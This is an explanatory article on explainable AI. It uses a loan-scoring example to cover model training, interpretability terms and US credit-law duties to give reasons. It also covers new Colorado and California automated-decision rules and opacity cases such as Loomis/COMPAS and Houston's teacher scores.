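# Why explainable AI became a legal and ethical requirement, and how explanations help developers understand what models learn

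## What a learned model is and what it means to explain one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how people can understand the outputs of AI systems. Most of this work concerns machine-learned models, which are computer programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to select benefit claims for checking. People often cannot find out why a decision went against them, and often the engineers who built the model do not know either.

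### Fitting a model to examples

Take a lender with records of several thousand past loans. For each borrower the records give yearly income, years in the current job, the number of missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. Income, job years and missed payments are attributes: properties of the case that a model receives as input (many papers call them features). The lender wants a rule that turns the attributes of a new applicant into a score, high for people who are likely to repay. The simplest kind of rule multiplies each attribute by a number and adds up the results:

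score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × years in job + w₃ × missed payments

The letters b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training is the search for values that make the scores best match what the past borrowers did. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, define machine learning similarly, as optimising parameters so that the model's behaviour reflects the data.

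A computer does this in small steps. It starts from arbitrary parameter values, scores every past borrower and adds up the error, which grows when someone who repaid gets a low score or someone who defaulted gets a high one. For each parameter, it then calculates whether a slightly larger or smaller value would reduce the total error, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. Suppose that partway through, the penalty for a missed payment is 90 points, but the records contain many people who missed one payment and repaid anyway. The rule scores those people too low, and a smaller penalty would reduce the total error, so the next step lowers the penalty to, say, 89. After many rounds, no small change reduces the error any further, and training stops.

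Suppose it stops here, with income counted in thousands:

score = 300 + 4 × income + 10 × years in job − 60 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who reaches 420. An applicant with an income of 30, two years in the job and one missed payment gets 300 + 120 + 20 − 60 = 380, so the lender refuses the loan. The 60-point deduction for the missed payment came from training, and nobody at the lender chose it. People did choose the pass mark of 420, presumably by weighing lost business against bad debts.

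Training of this kind only reduces error. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a model can achieve low error through correlation alone, and that some of what people want from a decision is hard to express in a formula for error. A firm that automates hiring, for example, wants productive staff but also wants to act ethically and within the law. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to this mismatch between what training optimises and what people care about. That seems right for developers, but it is less obviously a full explanation for refused applicants, who may want reasons even from a model with no faults.

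### Why a short rule can be read and a large network cannot

The loan rule has three parameters that each multiply one of the applicant's attributes. The 300 is a fourth parameter, but every applicant gets it, so it doesn't explain any difference between their scores. Anyone can do the three multiplications on paper and say what the numbers mean. For example, one missed payment cancels the points from 15 thousand of income.

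A neural network contains the same sort of weighted sums, but many of them, arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The nonlinear function is the main reason a network is hard to interpret. A unit might compute income − 20 × missed payments − 15 and output zero whenever the total is negative. For the refused applicant the total is 30 − 20 − 15 = −5, so the unit outputs zero, and another thousand of income would make no difference to it. For someone with the same income and no missed payments the total is 15, and each extra thousand raises the output by one. Even in a single unit, then, the effect of extra income differs between applicants. In a large network the effect of one parameter can depend on thousands of others.

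Large networks also do too much arithmetic for a person to follow. Someone doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to work one case through a network of a billion parameters, even if the network used each parameter only once. They would probably still not find a reason for the result, because the intermediate numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. ISO/IEC note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision process, however freely people can inspect it.

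Lipton distinguishes several things people mean when they call a model readable. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it will converge to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models into the same categories, but uses algorithmic transparency to mean that people can inspect the path from input to output.

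The loan rule does well on all of these because it is short, and a longer weighted sum might not. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that people would also be unable to work out a decision in their heads from a very large number of simple rules. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can have 1,024 endings if it is ten questions deep, so one applicant's route through it is easy to follow but the whole tree is not. Lipton even suggests that a deep tree or a weighted sum over very many attributes can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reject the division into readable models and black boxes, and say that difficulty begins at as few as ten parameters. A clerk could still do a sum of that size on paper, but understanding what the parameters mean is harder, because their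 meaning can depend on which other attributes the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, the 10 points per year in the loan rule might partly reflect the applicant's age.

An interpretable model is one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. Interpretability is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is reading the model. Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, is close in form to the loan rule. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts it as inherently understandable but adds that understanding it takes some expertise.

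### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification

Writers on explainable AI have never agreed on its vocabulary. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers and found no common definition of either explainability or interpretability. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how it reached a decision, and interpretability to why. ISO/IEC use explainability as an umbrella term that excludes transparency. The refusal at 380 is simple enough to show how these terms differ.

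*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system, its data, its purpose and its limits. A lender that publishes the formula and the pass mark is being transparent. The ISO/IEC definition also requires communicating the information to the people concerned. NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

*Interpretability* is a property of the model and does not depend on what its owner publishes. The loan rule would be just as interpretable if the lender kept it secret. A lender that released every parameter of a billion-parameter network would be transparent, but applicants still would not understand how the network reached its decisions.

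An *explanation* is an account, addressed to someone, of why a model gave an output or how it works in general. The refused applicant might be told that the missed payment cost 60 points and that without it the score would have been 440, enough to pass. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to describe what people expect from an explanation. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, in this case refusal instead of approval. They expect one or two causes, seldom the complete set. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes. The explanation about the missed payment fits that description well, but so does telling the applicant that an income of 40 instead of 30 would have brought the score to exactly 420.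 Both are true of the same rule, so someone has to choose between them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, argues that no text is an explanation in itself, because whether it works depends on the recipient's knowledge, situation and goals.

A *justification* is an account of why a decision was right or permitted. To show that refusing an applicant with a score of 380 is fair, the lender needs facts that are not in the formula: that people who score below 420 default more often, that the law allows these attributes, and that the missed payment on file belongs to this applicant. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. Sometimes these reasons coincide. If the rule took off 60 points for a surname beginning with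 K, the lender could fully explain a refusal without justifying it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, split justification into an epistemic part, which concerns whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. Developers usually establish reliability by measuring the model's error on records kept out of training. This gives a good estimate of future error if there are enough of these records and new applicants resemble the old ones. The test does not require looking inside the model, so a model can pass or fail it whether or not people can read how it works. Huang and Grote hold that justification concerns the use of a model for everyone it might be applied to, though they acknowledge an opposing view that it must give the reasons for the particular decision. The loan case suggests that an applicant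 needs both kinds of justification, because a sound model can still wrongly refuse a loan if the missed payment was somebody else's.

Scholars and standards bodies disagree about how closely explanation and justification should be tied. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which studies the giving of reasons in law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. Under the looser ISO/IEC definitions, a justification identifies considerations sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected the system, and putting those considerations into understandable words counts as an explanation. A lender could then "explain" the refusal with good reasons that played no part in the score. Freiesleben and König object to such accounts, which persuade people without being true of the model.

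Górski, by contrast, starts from judges, who are expected to give legally sound reasons for their decisions, not to disclose which neurons fired. Górski thinks a refused borrower should likewise receive the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them, since formulas and weights would not help. This is persuasive about what most applicants can use. But an applicant who gets only a justification cannot tell whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced the decision, which would make it easier for a lender to hide the real ones. The same worry arose with early expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules and offered those rules, restated, as explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* recounts how researchers found this inadequate and turned to justifications, which they argued led to better adoption, and it warns that justifications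 can drift towards persuasion.

### One output or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes how a model works across all cases, and a *local* one accounts for a single output. "A missed payment lowers the score by as much as six years in the job raise it" is a global statement about the loan rule. It is accurate, but it doesn't help an applicant with an income of 20, two years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 400 and fails for other reasons. Górski mentions the same problem in larger models, where income may carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case.

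Both sorts of explanation can be read directly from an interpretable model. When nobody can read the model, engineers compute a *post hoc explanation* after training. LIME, a widely used method, varies the applicant's attributes slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple rule to the results that holds only for cases near that applicant. Other methods estimate how much each attribute contributed to the output (feature attribution, often using Shapley values) or look for a small change that would reverse the decision (a counterfactual explanation). Any post hoc explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning true of what the model computes. This problem does not arise when the explanation is the model's own calculation. Lipton remarks that people also explain their decisions afterwards in words, without any access to the workings of their brains.

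### Who asks, and for what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who want explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do. These groups correspond roughly to four parties in the loan case. One is the deployer, the European Union's term for the organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the provider that develops it.

| Who asks | Usual knowledge, after Dhar and colleagues | Aim | Question about the refusal |
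|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Little about lending or models | To understand, contest or change the decision | What counted against me, and is it correct? |
| The deployer and its staff | Much about lending, little about models | To rely on scores sensibly and defend their own conduct | Can we stand behind a refusal at 380? |
| The regulator or auditor | Some of both | To check fairness, robustness and compliance | Does the rule treat applicants lawfully? |
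| The developer | Little about lending, much about models | To find faults and improve the model | Why did training settle on 60? |

Dhar and colleagues note that the roles overlap, as when a developer acts as an auditor for a while. The differences between roles still affect which methods are useful. Dhar and colleagues recommend local explanations for operators and the people affected, who care about particular cases, and global ones for developers and auditors. Developers can also benefit from explanations of a network's internal parts that would mean nothing to a borrower. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the model's inner workings, for example by focusing on the inputs that the person can change. A developer looking for a fault needs an explanation that is faithful to those workings.

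Biecek and Samek divide explainable AI into two cultures. One serves users, customers and patients, is concerned with law, ethics and trust, and values simple explanations. The other serves the people who build and test models, and values explanations that are faithful to the model and the data, even if they are complicated. They think researchers have neglected the developers' side, partly because reviewers keep asking for studies with ordinary users even when those users will never see the method's output. The division is crude, as they admit, and regulators in particular belong partly to both cultures.

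The division does separate two purposes, though, which are answering for decisions and understanding what a model learns. Someone answering for the refusal at 380 can take the 60-point penalty as given, but has to tell the applicant about it and defend its use. To understand the learning, a person needs to know which past borrowers raised or lowered the penalty, and whether it would remain if the model were trained again on next year's loans.

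## Reasons for a refusal: the duty to explain in American law

Loan applicants in the United States have had a legal right to reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, long before any lender used a neural network. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Lenders often refused married women credit in their own names, or discounted a wife's earnings, assuming she would soon stop work. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusals. The Senate committee behind the change expected that having to state reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where they fell short and have a chance to correct any wrong information the lender had used.

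Congress knew about statistical scoring when it amended the act. The amended act protects applicants from age discrimination but lets lenders consider age in "empirically derived" scoring systems that are statistically sound. Lenders have therefore had a duty to explain scores for about as long as they have had to explain loan officers' judgments.

### What the notice has to contain

Regulation B contains the detailed rules for applying the act. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. After an adverse action, meaning a refusal or a worsening of terms, the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards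 or reach a qualifying score, so in the loan example it cannot just reply that 380 is less than 420.

Most of the detail is in the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender that follows it in good faith has a defence if someone sues. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only attributes that the system scores, and must include any that was a principal reason, even when the applicant will not see the connection with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". If the car's age was a principal reason, the lender must name it and cannot substitute something that sounds more sensible.

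The law requires the notice to be faithful, meaning that it must give the actual reasons for the refusal. This requirement is decades older than the technical literature on faithfulness. The notice must explain the decision but does not have to justify it, so a lender that cites the age of an applicant's car does not have to show that a car's age is related to unpaid loans.

The same principle applies to decisions made in stages. If a lender first scores an application and then passes it to a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that refuses automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason.

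The commentary is less demanding on other points. It sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, which fits Miller's finding that people expect only one or two causes. Lenders also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This is harder to defend, because although most people can guess that a short residence hurt them, someone who reads "age of automobile" cannot tell whether the car was too old or too new. The Senate committee wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, and a bare label does not always show them.

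### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

When a score combines many attributes, the lender needs a way to pick the principal reasons for a refusal. The commentary describes two methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each attribute with an average, and the reasons are the attributes on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

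To try both methods on the refused applicant, suppose that applicants near the pass mark average an income of 33,000, 4.8 years in the job and one missed payment, while all applicants average 40,000, 5 years and 0.4 missed payments. The loan rule gives 4 points per thousand of income and 10 per year in the job, and subtracts 60 per missed payment.

| Attribute | Refused applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall in points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall in points |
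|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 33 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4.8 | 28 | 5 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Score | 380 | 420 | 40 | 486 | 106 |

The first method ranks the short time in the job as the main reason, followed by income. It leaves out the missed payment, because people who only just pass have typically missed one too. The second method ranks income first, the missed payment second and the short time in the job last. A lender that lists two reasons could lawfully send either "length of employment, income" or "income, missed payments".

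Both notices are true. One explains why the applicant did worse than people who barely got a loan, and the other why the applicant did worse than applicants in general. The lender chooses the comparison, and nothing in the commentary obliges it to tell the applicant which one it chose. The choice may not matter much with three attributes, since the lender could list them all, but it matters more when a system scores thirty attributes and reports four.

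Neither method checks what would have reversed the decision. Without the missed payment, this applicant would have scored 440 and got the loan. If the missed payment was really somebody else's, an applicant who is told "length of employment, income" has no reason to look for the error, although correcting it would be enough to get the loan. An objection that the missed payment was a principal reason, and so had to be disclosed, would probably fail because the lender followed a method that the commentary describes and accepts.

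### The credit report behind the decision

An older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, partly fills this gap. It governs the agencies that collect people's credit histories and the companies that use their reports. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must say so, name the agency, and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender learned of the missed payment from a credit report, the applicant can use this notice to find it, even if the ECOA notice does not mention it.

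Lenders often buy a credit score along with the report. If the score contributed to a refusal, the lender must disclose it together with up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries about the applicant's report. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision. An applicant refused for having too little time in their job might receive key factors about high card balances, which lowered the score but were not the reason for the refusal. The CFPB's commentary therefore treats the two duties as separate, so a lender does not satisfy ECOA by disclosing the key factors or the fact that it consulted a report. If it refused because the report showed overdue debts, it must give the overdue debts as the reason.

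A borrower's rights under the FCRA depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower refused after the lender reviews their rental history, whose rights depend on how the lender obtained that record. Under ECOA, the lender must name the factor behind the refusal regardless of its source. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies in unfair lending.

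### When no attribute has points of its own

Both of the commentary's methods assume that each attribute contributes points independently of the others. That is true of the loan rule but not of a neural network. Take the single unit described earlier, which computes income − 20 × missed payments − 15 and outputs zero if the total is negative. The output is 0 for the refused applicant and 25 for someone with an income of 40 and no missed payments. The share of this difference due to income depends on which attribute is changed first. Raising the refused applicant's income to 40 first adds 5 points, and removing the missed payment then adds 20. In the other order, removing the missed payment adds 15 and the extra income adds 10. Income therefore accounts for either 5 or 10 points, and the unit's formula gives no reason to prefer one order. Shapley values average each attribute's contribution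 over all possible orders. For a plain weighted sum, they reproduce the shortfalls of the commentary's second method.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Being unable to identify the reasons does not, in the bureau's view, remove the duty to state them. The bureau also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender relying on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

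A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. Lenders had been ticking whichever reason came closest. The bureau pointed out that models now used data the forms were not designed for, and that the closest reason might not be specific enough. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender treated profession as a sign of future income.

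Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both among the 67 documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars created no duties. They interpreted the act, the regulation and the commentary, which still bind lenders and make no exception for complicated systems. A lender that does not know which factors its model used cannot accurately describe them.

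However, lenders no longer face a clear warning, and they have somewhat more room to argue that their methods comply. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its own two methods. A network doesn't assign points to attributes, so it has no such results to compare with. A lender can say that its feature attributions are the nearest equivalent, and the bureau no longer has guidance in place instructing lenders to prove that these are accurate. Applicants can still bring ECOA claims themselves, but they would need to show that the stated reasons were not the real ones, which is difficult without access to the model.

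The bureau has since amended Regulation B itself. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page summarises the main changes in a rule of 22 April 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effects on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center. A second rule that spring revised the collection of data on small-business lending, according to KPMG (2026). Neither rule altered the duty to give reasons.

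The first change makes the reasons less useful for one of their original purposes. Suppose a notice names length of residence, and length of residence lowers the scores of one ethnic group more than others. An applicant could once have built an ECOA claim on that without showing that the lender meant to discriminate, but the amended regulation no longer allows this. The change may not last. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the bureau over the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October.

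### Beyond credit: Colorado and California

From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will extend duties of this kind to other decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, aimed at discrimination by "high-risk" systems, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, among other things. The new law is largely about disclosure. California has added rules on automated decisions to its consumer privacy law, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's.

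Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits. Both require companies to tell people the following.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | That the company used or will use automated technology in a decision affecting the person, and how to get more information. A prominent public notice or link is enough. | The rights to opt out and to get information, and the ban on retaliation. Which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output it is, how the company uses it and whether it is the only factor. What part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. |
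| After the decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without being asked: a plain description of the decision and of the technology's role in it, the person's rights, and how to request the system's name, version and developer and the types, categories and sources of data. | On request: the system's specific purpose, how it processed the person's information to produce the output, the output itself, the outcome, how the company used the output, and how it will use it in future decisions. |
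| What the person can do | Correct inaccurate data, and ask for human review and reconsideration as far as is commercially reasonable. | Opt out, or appeal to a human with power to overturn the decision, depending on which the company offers. Some uses are exempt. |

Colorado's statute requires a description of the role the technology played, but not the reasons for the decision. A lender could arguably comply by writing that it used an automated score to decide the application. The statute comes closest to requiring reasons in its definition of human review, which says the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but it gives the refused person no matching right. The legislature left the details to the attorney general, and the duty to give reasons appeared in draft rules.

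The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), borrows heavily from credit law. A company would have to describe the principal reasons specifically. "Internal standards or policies" would be too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. The draft goes further than Regulation B because it would also require the company to disclose any inference or score that a reason rests on. For an inference, the company would have to disclose the underlying data too, for example that it inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from employment history and location. The draft's example of a score is a tenant who pays a double deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage, calculated from rental history and a credit score.

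A company can easily disclose an inference when a vendor's software outputs something labelled "socioeconomic status". But if a network forms an equivalent pattern internally, with no label, the company may not know it has an inference to disclose.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, reads Colorado's proposed rules as putting a company in breach if it cannot explain the principal reasons for an adverse result. On that reading, an employer could not use a tool for employment decisions in the state if the vendor cannot supply reasons for individual outputs. This essentially applies the withdrawn federal circular's position to hiring. The draft rules are also more exacting about data. Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, notes that companies would have to name each source, down to the particular data broker, school or former employer, and trace information from an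 aggregator back to its origin.

Business groups objected to much of this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce to a revised draft of 6 October and asked for at least twelve months after publication before the rules applied. Crenshaw also objected to a presumption that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the result agreed with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation, since a reviewer might reach the same result independently. The objection has some merit, but without some presumption a company could always say that its staff had made up their own minds. The draft also allowed companies to rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

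Crenshaw also feared that people could work out a proprietary model from disclosed scores. They could do this with a simple model. The loan rule has four parameters, so four applicants who compared their attributes and scores would usually have enough equations to solve for all four parameters. A large network would take far more applicants. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore also the easiest to copy. The statute lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the person that they are withholding something.

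Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), instead asked for stronger rules. By 2 December the state had adopted a final version. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review. Because the department revised its drafts, the August wording is a better guide to its intentions than to the final duties.

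A lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed over the 2024 act in April 2026 could also delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was already suspended. But the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page mentions no suspension and gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, and Zweifel-Keegan gave the same date in late November.

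Even if enforcement starts on schedule, it may be light. Unlike ECOA, the new law does not let refused applicants sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for this work for the budget year ending in mid-2027, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

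In Colorado, a lender can use the same notice that satisfies ECOA and, where it applies, the FCRA, but only if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. The lender in the loan example could keep its existing letter and add a line about its scoring system and the applicant's rights.

California's rules are part of privacy law, like the European right to an explanation. They apply to fewer companies than Colorado's, which have no size threshold. California covers a business only if it has annual revenue of at least roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The privacy law also exempts data covered by federal financial-privacy law, which probably excludes much ordinary bank lending.

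The two states differ most over human involvement. California's rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a loan officer knows how to interpret the score of 380, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to approve the loan anyway. In Colorado, the same lender would still owe the applicant a notice if the score played more than a trivial part in the refusal and affected the outcome.

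## How opacity became a public problem

A model is opaque when people with a stake in its output cannot find out how the model reached it. American lenders had been giving reasons for credit scores for about forty years before opacity became a general worry. The worry grew when courts, schools and benefit offices began to use scores they were not required to explain. Opacity can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

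### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, separated three kinds of opacity in a 2016 article on machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or government knows how its system works but won't disclose it. The second is lack of technical knowledge. Most borrowers, for example, couldn't read a lender's code even if the lender published it. The third comes from the scale and complexity of learned models, which even the people who built them may not understand. Burrell attributed this third kind to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls it "cognitive mismatch".

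*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Burrell drew these distinctions so that people could match remedies to problems. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests that better teaching and independent advisers could help people who lack technical knowledge, and that models people can read could replace complex ones, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Secrecy is harder to remove because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) similarly holds that systems able to explain themselves could deal with complexity and lack of knowledge, but that secrecy is a different sort of problem. That seems right, because if the owner of a secret model also controls its explanations, people will learn only what the owner allows.

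### A secret score at sentencing: Loomis and COMPAS

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe. COMPAS rates a defendant from one to ten on the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

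Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge a score whose workings Northpointe kept as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the information used to produce it. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. But he could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers. In the loan example, this would be like showing the applicant the missed payment and the total of 380, but not the 60-point penalty. Loomis could have corrected a wrong arrest count but not argued that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

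The court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report must warn them about the tool's secrecy and other limits. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim nobody could really check. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding" of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) argued that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

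So the main obstacle was secrecy, and the judges' lack of technical knowledge made it worse. Complexity probably mattered little. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with only four attributes (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. This suggests that a court could have had a readable model of about the same accuracy, though it doesn't show that COMPAS itself is simple.

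Outsiders were still able to test the results despite the secrecy. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they went on to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same for both groups, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

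Both can be right. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people each, in which a tool flags some as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who go on to reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 (60% of those flagged) | 150 (60% of those flagged) |
| Flagged people who do not | 200 | 100 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500, or 40% | 100 of 750, or 13% |

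A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which was roughly Northpointe's point. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B, which was ProPublica's point. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, soon proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes cannot have equally reliable flags in both groups and also the same rates of false positives and false negatives. Publishing the formula would not have settled which measure mattered more, because that is a question of justification, and people who know exactly how the score works can still disagree about it.

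### Scores that teachers could not check

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their students' test results had grown. The software company SAS compared the growth of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. For example, growth 3 points below average with a standard error of 1.5 gives a score of −2. The school board counted teachers with scores of −2 or lower as ineffective. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of ineffective teachers, and between 20% and 25% of them left in each of three school years.

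SAS would not show its equations or code to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores itself. The teachers' union hired an expert who had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. When someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that would have meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's report.

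The union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let one claim proceed, that teachers had no fair chance to contest their scores. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed for drug use after a laboratory destroyed their urine samples. The controllers needed to test the samples, so general information about the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith reasoned that a general description of the scoring method was not enough for teachers either. He rejected the union's other claims. One was that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, but the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the union's experts had conceded some correlation between scores and teachers' effects on test results.

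The two courts treated trade secrets differently. In Wisconsin it was enough that Loomis could check his answers, but in Texas teachers also had to be able to check the calculation. This is partly because the scores carried different weight. Houston's policies made it hard for any hearing officer to ignore a low score, while the judge in Wisconsin claimed to have given COMPAS little weight. Smith also saw no need to force SAS to publish anything, since a public body that cannot explain its decisions because of another party's trade secret can stop making decisions that way. Europe's highest court later faced a similar conflict over trade secrets in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's credit scoring.

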